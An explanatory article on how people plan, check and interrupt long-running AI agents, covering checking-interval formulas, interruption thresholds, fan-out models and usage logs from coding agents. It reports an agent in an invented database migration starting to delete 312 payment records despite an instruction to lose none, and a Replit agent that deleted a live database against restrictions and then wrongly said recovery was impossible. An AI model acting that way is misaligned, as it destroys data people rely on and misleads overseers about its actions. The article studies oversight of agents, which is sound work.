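# What people do when AI agents work for hours: planning, checking and interrupting

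## What a long agent run is, and the three jobs left to people

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. Its tools might include a code runner, a web browser or a connection to a company's files. The best agents of late 2026 can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the people who start them do little of the work by hand. Most of what people still do falls into three jobs: planning the run, checking results along the way, and interrupting the agent when it goes wrong.

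OpenAI divides work in a similar way across its whole laboratory. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers direct agents that carry out well-defined pieces of work, some of them big enough to keep a skilled person busy for a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

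### How an agent works

"Agent" has no generally accepted definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The programmer Simon Willison defines it as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program, which engineers call a scaffold, connects the model to the computer. The scaffold sends the model the person's goal, any standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its input, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model, which produces the next call. This loop ends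 when the model replies without calling a tool. On a long run, the text can outgrow what the model can take in, and the scaffold then replaces the older parts with a summary. The summary can leave out details, including some of what the person asked for.

A session is one continuous piece of work between a person and an agent, made up of turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question or when the person stops it. Anthropic times turns this way in Claude Code, its coding agent. An approval is a person's permission for one action that the agent has proposed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical moment, when the agent asks midway through a task to run a command or change the code, and the developer accepts or refuses. Claude Code asks about every action unless the user changes the settings.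 Auto-approve is the setting that lets an agent act without asking. An interruption is when the person stops the agent while it is working, and a check-in is when the agent itself stops to ask a question or get a decision.

### One run from start to finish

Suppose a developer at a theatre-ticket company has to move the company's records from an old database to a new one that runs on a different system. The example is invented but ordinary. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that observed 19 developers at work. One of them brought a smaller job of the same sort, moving a blog's backend to a PostgreSQL database.

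The developer spends twenty minutes writing the instructions. The website must run on the new database without losing any bookings or payments, and the old database must stay untouched until she signs off. She splits the work into five parts: recreate the tables; copy the data; adapt the website's code and switch on the new database's consistency rules; run both databases side by side and compare their results; and move the live site to the new database. The agent may run any command on a test copy under auto-approve, but it needs her approval for anything that touches the live site.

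| Turn | Time | What the agent does | How the turn ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:20–9:35 | Recreates the tables | Check-in: the old records give performance times without a time zone |
| 2 | 9:40–10:40 | Completes the tables, copies the data | The agent finishes |
| 3 | 11:00–11:25 | Converts the performance times again | The agent finishes |
| 4 | 11:30–13:10 | Adapts the code, switches on the rules | Interruption |
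| 5 | 13:20–15:10 | Completes the code, compares the databases | The agent finishes |
| 6 | 15:30–15:45 | Moves the live site, after an approval | The agent finishes |

At the check-in she answers that the times are London times. At 10:40 the agent correctly reports that every table has as many rows as before. Matching row counts don't show that the contents are right, so she opens twenty bookings from different months in both databases. A July performance at 19:30 now shows as 20:30 because the agent treated every time as winter time. She describes the fault and the agent redoes the conversion.

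The worse mistake comes just after one o'clock. The new database requires every payment to belong to an existing customer, but 312 old payments belong to customers whose accounts the staff deleted years ago. The agent starts deleting those payments, which would satisfy the rule. Auto-approve allows the command because it affects only the test copy. The developer, who has the log open in a second window, sees the command and stops the run because the accountants need those payments. She tells the agent to restore them from the old database and attach them to a placeholder customer.

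### Planning, checking and interrupting

Planning means setting the goal and the limits, dividing the goal into smaller tasks that a person can assign and check separately (decomposition), and deciding how much the agent may do without asking. Where one task ends and the next begins can make a large difference to how hard an error is to fix. In the database run, one task ends once the data has been copied. An error in the performance times is easy to fix at that point, but it would have taken much more work three hours later, when the website's code had been adapted to the wrong times. Planning also continues after the run starts. When the developer answered the question about time zones, she made a planning decision that she had not known she would have to make.

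An intermediate result is anything the agent produces before the end of a run, such as a plan, a test result or a partial draft. Checking means comparing such a result with the goal, preferably by a test that the agent has not already run. The developer's twenty bookings were a test of this kind, but a second count of the rows would not have been. The agent's actions also need checking, and Wu and colleagues separate these from the code it writes. A command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, and the finished code may show no trace of either. If the agent had deleted the 312 payments, the code would still have looked fine and the rule would have held.

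The developer interrupted the agent when she stopped the deletion. Intervention is a broader term for any human input that changes the course of a run after it has started, so her correction at eleven o'clock was also an intervention, though the agent had already stopped by itself. Interrupting is difficult mostly because of timing. Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off in deciding when an agent should ask for help: a question takes the developer away from other work, while an unquestioned wrong assumption creates repair work later. A person deciding whether to interrupt a turn faces the same trade-off, usually with less information about what the agent is about to do.

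### The comparison with executive function

Some writers liken these jobs to executive function, psychologists' term for the mental processes that keep behaviour directed at a goal despite habit or distraction. In 2000, Akira Miyake and colleagues distinguished three of these processes in an influential study of 137 students. Updating is holding information in mind and replacing it as things change; in one test, students had to recall the last few letters of a list without knowing when it would end. Shifting is moving between tasks, such as adding and subtracting in alternation. Inhibition is holding back a strong but wrong response, as when someone sees the word "red" printed in blue ink and has to name the ink colour. People who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the others, but the three abilities were separable.

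Updating corresponds to planning: the developer keeps "no payment lost" in mind and revises the plan when an unexpected fact turns up. Inhibition corresponds closely to interrupting, because deleting the payments was the quick and obvious way to make a failing rule hold, and something had to stop it. The match between shifting and checking is the loosest. Checking requires a person to leave other work, look at the agent's result and then return, but it also requires comparing the result with a standard, which switching between tasks does not.

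Executive function is used here as an analogy. It is not an established term in research on agents, and it misleads in one important way. In psychology, one person has the goal, sees what happens and acts, so all three processes belong to that person. In an agent run, a person and a machine divide them. The model's input included the instruction to lose no payment, but only the developer knew that the accountants needed the old payments. The instruction alone did not keep the agent from attempting the deletion, and she could stop it only because she happened to be looking at the log. The agent also did some of all three jobs itself. It broke each of the five parts into steps, counted rows to test its own copy, and stopped itself over the time zones. How much of these jobs an agent does depends on the model, the settings and the instructions, and can change from one turn to the next.

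### Supervisory control and the roles of the user

Engineers described this kind of work long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan's framework of human supervisory control grew out of research on systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. Park and colleagues summarise its five stages. In the planning stage, the supervisor learns how the process and the machine behave and sets the goals, constraints and strategy. In the teaching stage, the supervisor turns the plan into instructions. In the monitoring stage, the supervisor watches the machine and judges whether it is progressing as intended. In the intervening stage, the supervisor revises the instructions or takes more direct control. In the learning stage, the supervisor reviews the main events and decisions to inform the next plan.

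Two loops connect the stages. A supervisor who intervenes with new instructions returns to teaching, as the developer did after she found the wrong performance times. Once the task has ended satisfactorily, the supervisor goes from learning back to planning. The developer might, for example, add a line to the agent's standing instructions that it must never delete records to satisfy a rule. This work on managing agents in general, rather than on the current task, is called meta-work.

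Sheridan's stages include the three jobs and two more, teaching and learning. They fit agents imperfectly because the older machines mostly executed goals or instructions that people had specified, whereas a coding agent works out its own method. The agent chose the step of deleting payments itself, despite the instruction to lose none. Because agents choose their own methods, Park and colleagues doubted that the framework could be applied to them unchanged, and rebuilt it with seven stages.

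Another way to describe the arrangement is by the part that the user plays. Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels of agent autonomy in 2025 and named each after the user's role:

- An operator decides what happens at each step, and the agent acts on command.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and the two hand tasks back and forth.
- A consultant leaves the lead to the agent, which comes back for knowledge or preferences.
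- An approver hears from the agent only when it needs consent, for instance for a risky action, or cannot get further alone.
- An observer watches and can stop the agent, but has no other part in the run.

The developer in the database run was a consultant at 9:35 and an approver when the live site moved. Through the long auto-approved stretches she was close to an observer. A role therefore describes a stretch of a run better than a person or a product. Users may also find it hard to place themselves on the scale. Wu and colleagues included the five roles in a draft survey, but pilot participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret. The final version instead asked for a point between close supervision and independent work. The pilot involved only three people thinking aloud, so it is thin evidence against the scale, but it is a reason to be careful with surveys that rely on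 it.

### How long agents can work

The usual measure of how much an agent can do alone is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

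METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from human time. If h is the horizon and t is the time that a skilled person needs, the curve has the form

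p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is one half. The length at which it reaches 80% is h divided by 4^(1/β), so with β equal to 1, purely as an illustration, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would be a horizon of under seven hours at 80%.

A success rate of one half can come largely from tasks the agent always completes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who restarts a failed run will therefore often get another failure.

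The exact hours are less reliable than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The same proportional increase in horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty is much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours.

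A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a skilled person, not by how long an agent runs unattended. Suppose the database move would take a skilled person three working days, or 24 hours. The agent worked for five hours and 25 minutes, and its longest stretch without human input was an hour and 50 minutes. Only the 24 hours can be compared with a time horizon, because agents usually complete a task several times faster than people do. The time between human inputs also depends on other things, such as how often the agent asks for input and how soon the person steps in. In recorded use, most turns last under a minute.

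A long horizon is also weak evidence that an agent can work unsupervised. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor who does not know the project. One of the original study's main authors also notes that no task involves several rounds of exchange between the agent and a person (METR, 2026). Some work, probably including work on a ticket company's payment records, is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors are costly and hard to detect.

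Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

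Figures from real work are also lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from OpenAI's own data that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That would put the task length at which they succeed half the time at a few hours at most. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate real horizons, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI for tasks with an 80% success rate. The size of that factor is doubtful because the benchmark figure was extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR, but the 46% result is consistent with real horizons being shorter than benchmarks suggest.

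An agent's horizon does not measure how much human labour it saves. METR warns that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. To calculate the saving, researchers would need to know how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves during a task. They could learn this only from richer sources such as editor logs or screen recordings.

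## How often to check a run and when to interrupt it: the models

Frequent checks use up the hours an agent was meant to save, while rare checks let it build on a mistake for a long time. Models of this trade-off come from reliability engineering, interface design and robotics, and the oldest predate language models by decades.

### A rule for the checking interval

A simple rule for the best interval takes only a few lines to derive. It is an illustration, not an established law about agents. Suppose that a check takes c minutes, that serious errors arrive at random at a rate of λ per minute, and that all the work an agent does after an error is useless. A person who checks every T minutes spends c/T minutes on checks per minute of work. An error is equally likely at any point between two checks, so on average it spoils T/2 minutes of work before the next one. The total cost per minute is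 therefore

c/T + λT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c/λ)

If a check takes five minutes and a serious error occurs on average once every ten hours (λ = 1/600 per minute), T* is √6000, or about 77 minutes. Checks and spoiled work then each add about 6.5% to the working time, for a total overhead of 13%.

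So far we have assumed that a check finds every error. If each check instead catches an existing error with probability p, an error survives 1/p − 1 checks on average and spoils another T minutes of work each time. The expected loss per error becomes T/2 + T(1/p − 1), or T(1/p − 1/2). At p = 0.5, the loss for a given T triples, the best interval falls to about 45 minutes, and the overhead rises to about 22%.

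| Minutes between checks | Time spent on checks | Overhead if checks catch every error | Overhead if each check catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| 45 | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| 77 | 6% | 13% | 26% |
| 150 | 3% | 16% | 41% |
| 300 | 2% | 27% | 77% |

The formula assumes that errors are rare, so the figures in the bottom row of the table are somewhat too high. For a careful checker, doubling or halving the best interval raises the overhead only from 13% to 16%, so a rough guess at the error rate is good enough. Waiting too long adds far more overhead when the checker misses half the errors.

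Because of the square root, the best checking frequency also falls more slowly than the error rate. If the agent makes a tenth as many serious errors, the best interval grows only about threefold, to roughly four hours, and the overhead falls to 4%.

Computer engineers use the same formula to decide how often to save a long computation. In this version, the Young/Daly model, c is the time needed to save and 1/λ is the average time between failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies it to the training of a language model on 504 graphics chips, with an average of 56 hours between failures. In the early phases, the operators saved at about a third of the optimal frequency, and lost work made up most of the overhead. They later shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes. This was still 1.4 times the optimal interval, but the total overhead was 1.82%, close to the theoretical minimum of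 1.72%.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a similar law for agents that return to the last verified state when a check fails. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they correctly predicted the best interval between checks at every level of verification overhead they tried. These tests are good evidence for the arithmetic, but a program did the checking, so they don't show how well it fits people, who miss errors and get tired.

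### What the rule leaves out

The rule's most serious omission is irreversible actions. It assumes that the loss grows with the time since the last check, but an agent can delete a live database in a second. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit did this in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes, and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. No checking interval is short enough to prevent this, so the person has to approve the action beforehand or the agent must not have access. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, such as deleting files, sending emails or making purchases, and generally none for reading files or searching the web. The developer in the database example followed roughly this policy.

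Errors also make further errors more likely, whereas the rule assumes that they arrive at a constant rate. Yan and colleagues examined recorded coding sessions for two kinds of incident: false statements about the project, and actions the agent could not or should not have taken. They compared a model in which each incident temporarily raises the chance of more with one that ignores past incidents. The first model predicted the timing better on 78 sessions kept aside for testing, which contained 52 incidents. It also did better on 9,017 decisions from a separate benchmark, 270 of which were failures. They call the analysis exploratory and the labels provisional, but the pattern is plausible because a wrong statement stays in the text the agent works from. A supervisor who has just found an error should therefore check again sooner than usual. If the error rate has quadrupled, the best interval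 between checks is half as long.

The rule also gives equal weight to a minute of a person's time and a minute of an agent's time. If a wasted agent minute has only a tenth of the weight of a human minute, the best interval in the example rises from 77 minutes to about four hours. A deadline shortens the best interval, because lost agent time then delays people waiting for the result.

### A model of when users should confirm

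Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a more detailed model based on what users do when an agent makes a mistake. They first watched eight people supervise three commercial or open-source agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Except in a practice task, participants saw the result only at the end, which seven of the eight disliked.

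Most participants followed the same sequence, which Zhou and colleagues call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo:

1. The user compares the final screenshot with the result they wanted.
2. If something is wrong, the user goes through the history from the beginning to find the first bad step.
3. The user tells the agent what to change.
4. The agent repeats the work from that step to the end.

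All 40 trials reached confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. A frequent fault was a mismatch between the action in the agent's log and the one on the screen. One log listed a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July.

Some trials did not follow this pattern. In five, participants failed to identify an error. Two of the five involved a hotel that was slightly too expensive but better connected, which is not clearly a mistake. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the original error because they expected the agent to correct itself later. Two experienced players skipped the step-by-step search and went straight to the key moments. In two invoice trials, participants preferred to download the spreadsheet and fix it themselves.

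The model divides a task into steps, each with its own probability of success. Once a step goes wrong, every later step counts as wrong too. Let V(i) be the shortest expected time to finish when the user has verified everything up to step i. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time is

confirm(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

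where the sum runs over every step m at which the first error could occur. The bracket contains the time to inspect each step up to the bad one, explain the fault, repeat the spoiled steps and finish the task from the last good step. An algorithm starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from every position.

The resulting schedules put checks where errors are likely. In a simulated 16-step task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the checks clustered around those four. When every step was equally reliable, the schedule had a check after nearly every step at 70% reliability or below, and a single check at the end at 99%. The square-root rule also puts checks further apart when steps are more reliable. With the times from that simulation (ten seconds to confirm a result and thirteen to inspect and redo a step), it would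 place them about four steps apart at 91% reliability and twelve steps apart at 99%.

### Testing the model with 48 users

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Each of 48 participants supervised a simulated agent twice in each of three kinds of task, once under each schedule, with an error at the same point both times. Shopping had eight steps at 87.5% reliability per step, image editing had 12 at 91% and Overcooked had 16 at 93%. At those rates, an agent would finish about a third of the tasks without an error. Each participant also did one trial with no error, so that they would not expect one every time.

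| Task | Time saved by intermediate checks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 47.6 seconds | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 17.4 seconds | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 49.0 seconds | 15.6% |
| All tasks | 35.8 seconds | 13.5% |

The average time fell from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Users spent more time on confirmation, but diagnosis took 17% less time and redoing work took 22% less. Nearly all the benefit came from errors near the start, where intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time. They saved about 2% for errors in the middle and added 4.5% for late errors, which makes sense because a check at the end catches a late error almost as soon.

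Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Only a minority felt the extra checks disrupted their work. Some wanted frequent checks for important tasks and few for trivial ones, but they could not reliably tell which tasks were trivial. Many thought shopping was easy, for example, although agents often failed at it.

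Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average, because users had fewer new steps to consider. In the square-root rule, c should therefore include only the fixed part of a check, such as finding one's place again. The part that grows in proportion to the new work takes the same total time over a run, however often the user checks. If two of the five minutes in the earlier example are fixed, the best interval is 49 minutes instead of 77.

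The 13.5% saving probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use. The paired trials all contained an error, whereas about a third of real runs at these reliability levels would contain none, and in those runs the extra checks would only add time. The tasks lasted about four minutes, so the result is little evidence about the effects of fatigue or divided attention over an afternoon. The model also assumes that users never approve a wrong result, which was not true of the eight people in the preliminary study. It accounts only for time, but Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

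Whether the result applies to current agents depends even more on their reliability. The experiment used error rates typical of agents that completed around 30% of multi-step tasks. On a short task, an agent that gets 99% of steps right needs only a check at the end, which participants disliked. Intermediate checks are now most useful in runs of hundreds of steps, where even a 1% error rate per step makes at least one mistake very likely.

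### When to interrupt

A checking interval is a plan made in advance. Someone who is watching the log, as the developer was when the agent began to delete payments, has to decide on the spot. The natural rule is to step in when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of stopping. If q is the probability that the agent is going wrong, L the loss that a stop would then prevent and s the cost of the stop, the condition is

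qL > s, or q > s/L

If a stop takes four minutes and a wrong turn would waste an hour, the threshold for stopping is a one in fifteen chance that the run has gone wrong. At that threshold, fourteen in fifteen stops interrupt a run that was going well, but they are still worth making. So a high share of needless interruptions is not by itself a sign of poor judgment. Signal detection measures can separate how well a supervisor recognises trouble from how readily they act on a suspicion.

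The rule goes back to Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which concerns the opposite case: software deciding whether to interrupt a person. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read the email that a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Acting had one value if the user did want this and another if not, and so did doing nothing. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants help and C the cost of acting when the user doesn't. The two options are equally good at the probability

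p* = C / (B + C)

and the program should act only above it. For a person watching an agent, C is the cost of the stop, s, and B is the loss avoided minus that cost, L − s, so p* becomes s/L as before.

In Horvitz's model, the threshold also depends on the circumstances. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, so the threshold is lower.

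Besides acting or doing nothing, LookOut could ask the user. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but asking also achieves less than taking the right action at once. The program therefore has two thresholds instead of one. It does nothing when the probability is below the lower threshold, asks when it is between the two, and acts when it is above the upper one. An agent that stops for a check-in is also choosing to ask. A supervisor can similarly read the last few commands before deciding whether to stop the run.

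Two recent works adapt the rule to cases where the stakes are higher. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a limit that rules out an action if the probability of a loss above a set size is too high, however good the action's expected value. This handles irreversible actions better than expected value alone, because an action with a large average gain can still carry a small chance of disaster.

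*RESCUE* (2026) considers alarms that prompt a robot's operator to stop an attempt and start again. It derives a break-even rate of false alarms, which is the loss avoided by stopping failures early divided by the extra loss from a false alarm. Above that rate, the operator does better to ignore the alarm. False alarms do a lot of damage here because a stop throws away the whole attempt. A coding agent can usually keep its work and continue after a pause, so its supervisor can tolerate many more false alarms. The same calculation applies to the models that some researchers have trained to interrupt agents automatically.

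Even when a stop is justified, stopping at the first sign of trouble is not always best. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* found that a robot swarm sometimes reaches a new goal sooner if the operator waits before redirecting it. Something similar probably holds for a coding agent halfway through a change to several files. If the change is harmless, letting the agent finish leaves the files in a consistent state for the user to correct, whereas stopping it midway may leave half of them unchanged.

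### How often an agent may fail before it asks

An agent can also use its own failures to decide when to ask for help. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) tested this in the game Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft tools in a fixed order. The agent divides a task into subtasks, and a subtask fails if it takes too many steps. After a failure, the agent tries to correct itself. If consecutive failures exceed a set limit, it asks a human expert. With a limit of three, it asks after the fourth failure.

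Ten people with Minecraft experience served as experts on 15 tasks. In one version of the system, the expert read the agent's log and gave advice directly. In another, a language model trained for the purpose questioned the expert and turned the answers into a plan.

| Version | Success, medium tasks | Success, hard tasks | Expert's time per hard task | Expert's share of total time, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
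| No human help | 64% | 10% | none | none |
| Expert reads the log | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds | 20.5% |
| Trained model questions the expert | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds | 6.3% |

Help from an expert raised the success rate on hard tasks from 10% to 82%, and a better way of asking for it cut the expert's time by about three quarters. Easy tasks succeeded every time without help.

Wang and colleagues then varied the limit on two tasks. For a wooden sword, the easier task, every run succeeded with a limit of up to five. For a stone pickaxe, success dropped sharply once the limit went above three. Raising the limit from one to three on the pickaxe cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%. Part of that drop may reflect longer runs, because an agent with a higher limit spends more time failing. But the expert's time in seconds also fell, levelling off at about 50 to 60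 seconds.

Wang and colleagues interpret this floor as the time a person needs to work out what the agent doesn't know and tell it, for example that digging down is the best way to find stone. This interpretation is reasonable for their agent, but the floor comes from one task and one system, and a model that already knew the game would not need the advice. More generally, a limit that is safe for a short task can ruin a longer one, because the agent has more chances to get into a state that it can't escape.

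How many failures to allow depends on why the agent fails. In METR's data, GPT-5's tasks split roughly evenly into ones it is sure to complete, ones it is sure to fail and ones with mixed results. If the mixed tasks have a success rate of one half, the chance of success is 50% on the first attempt, 17% after one failure, 10% after two and under 6% after three. It falls because each failure makes it more likely that the task is one the agent can't do, so asking for help after the first or second failure would usually be right. But in Minecraft, the agent often recovered even after three failures in a row, so waiting longer before asking for help saved the expert's time.

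### How many agents one person can supervise

A person who needs to look at an agent only occasionally can supervise others in between. Robotics researchers call the number that one person can manage the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. The formula is

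fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent works for 30 minutes unattended and then needs six minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can manage, is 30/6 + 1 = 6. In each 36-minute cycle, the person gives each agent six minutes and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

A high fan-out doesn't guarantee that more gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, and so its fan-out, without making it more useful. A more autonomous agent can also need longer instructions, which may cancel the gain.

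The formula also assumes perfect timing. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list its assumptions: requests arrive one at a time and the operator meets each at once, never sits idle while a vehicle needs help, and always attends to the right one. In practice two agents often need help together, and one of them has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula:

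fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Queues can have a large effect. Suppose the six agents still average 30 minutes alone and six minutes of attention, but both times vary at random. A standard queueing calculation, which assumes exponentially distributed times, then gives an average wait of about eight and a half minutes per request. With that wait, the revised formula gives a fan-out of only three. With four agents, the average wait is about four minutes and the formula gives a fan-out of four, which matches the number of agents assumed. The person is busy about 60% of the time with four agents and 81% with six. Earlier studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time.

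In Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, most of the delay came from operators not noticing problems. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones, with one of four levels of automated support. On average, drones spent 35 seconds waiting in a queue and 264 seconds waiting because the operator had not noticed that anything was wrong. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one person can supervise) by 36% to 67%. The drop was 36% even at the highest level of automation, where the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. With only three people at each level, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the finding matters for agents because a person can see a queue of questions but may not notice an agent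 that is confidently doing the wrong thing without asking any.

People also step in earlier than they would under the formula. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they stopped making progress, and got figures much higher than in actual use. Users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and gave them short-term goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. Interaction time also grows with the number of robots, because choosing which one to attend to and remembering what it was doing both take longer. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator believes it can. The larger the gap between the two, the further the real fan-out falls below what the robot's ability would allow. Both of the usual formulas overestimated fan-out.

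*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only intermittently and answers at most one question per period. Even a useful question can therefore delay another agent's, and the agent asking can't see that delay. In the paper's example, two coding agents pause at the same time, and one needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report. If the answer is already in the project's files, that agent should look for it there, because the other agent may have a question that only the person can answer. But asking early lets the agent work on other parts of the task while it waits. The best choice for one agent therefore depends on what the others need, which Horvitz's rule for a single decision leaves out.

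Some people already run more agents than the four in this example. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that nearly 28.6% of users inside OpenAI had managed five or more agents at once at some point in the study period. That figure doesn't measure how well they supervised the agents. The models suggest that when people run more agents than they can supervise, the result will mainly be errors that nobody notices.

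## What usage records show about approving, interrupting and being asked

The logs of coding agents show part of what people actually do, as opposed to what the formulas for checking and interrupting recommend. They record when each turn starts and ends, and sometimes what the user approved or stopped. Two large sets of logs come from Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Nearly all of this evidence concerns programming, where people can test an agent's work more easily than in law or medicine.

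### How Anthropic gathered its figures

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used two sources. One was the company's public API, the service through which other firms build products on Claude. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same run, so it analysed about a million tool calls one at a time. The other source was Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. All of the study's figures on turns and interruptions come from Claude Code.

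The software records when Claude starts and stops, so timing a turn takes no judgement, but assessing a task's complexity or the reason for an interruption does. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they had Claude classify them and compared the results with internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement in a tool call, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. This makes the study's figures for human involvement upper limits.

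Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the faults of this kind of analysis in more detail. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, groups similar answers and describes each group. If a question presupposes a problem, Claude will find one, however small, in every conversation. Its descriptions also sometimes overstate safety issues. The February study reduced the first fault by allowing answers such as "not inferable". The study's list of reasons for interrupting is still a model's interpretation of what users did, since nobody asked the users.

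### How long an agent works before it stops

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Anthropic points out that this growth was smooth. If better models had been the only cause, the figure should have jumped with each release. The company suggests that users also came to trust the tool, tried more ambitious tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled in about a month. A percentile depends on who is using the product at the time, so an influx of beginners can lower it even if nobody changes their habits. A change in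 who was using Claude Code could also partly explain the earlier rise.

Another company's data show a similar typical turn. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which 3.2 million people in the United States ran in the first week of June 2026. The median session had three turns, and the median turn lasted 63 seconds.

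The mean turn, however, lasted 396 seconds, slightly longer than the 90th percentile of 392 seconds, because a few turns were extremely long. The published percentiles imply that the longest tenth of turns accounts for at least two thirds of all turn time. So although a typical turn is short, agents spend most of their working time in turns long enough for a person to look away.

A long turn can mean that a user trusts the agent with a big job or that the agent is stuck, and duration alone doesn't show which. In 9% of Copilot turns, the agent's tools kept failing and it kept retrying. These turns had a median of 36 model calls, compared with nine or fewer for every other type of turn that Liu and colleagues identified.

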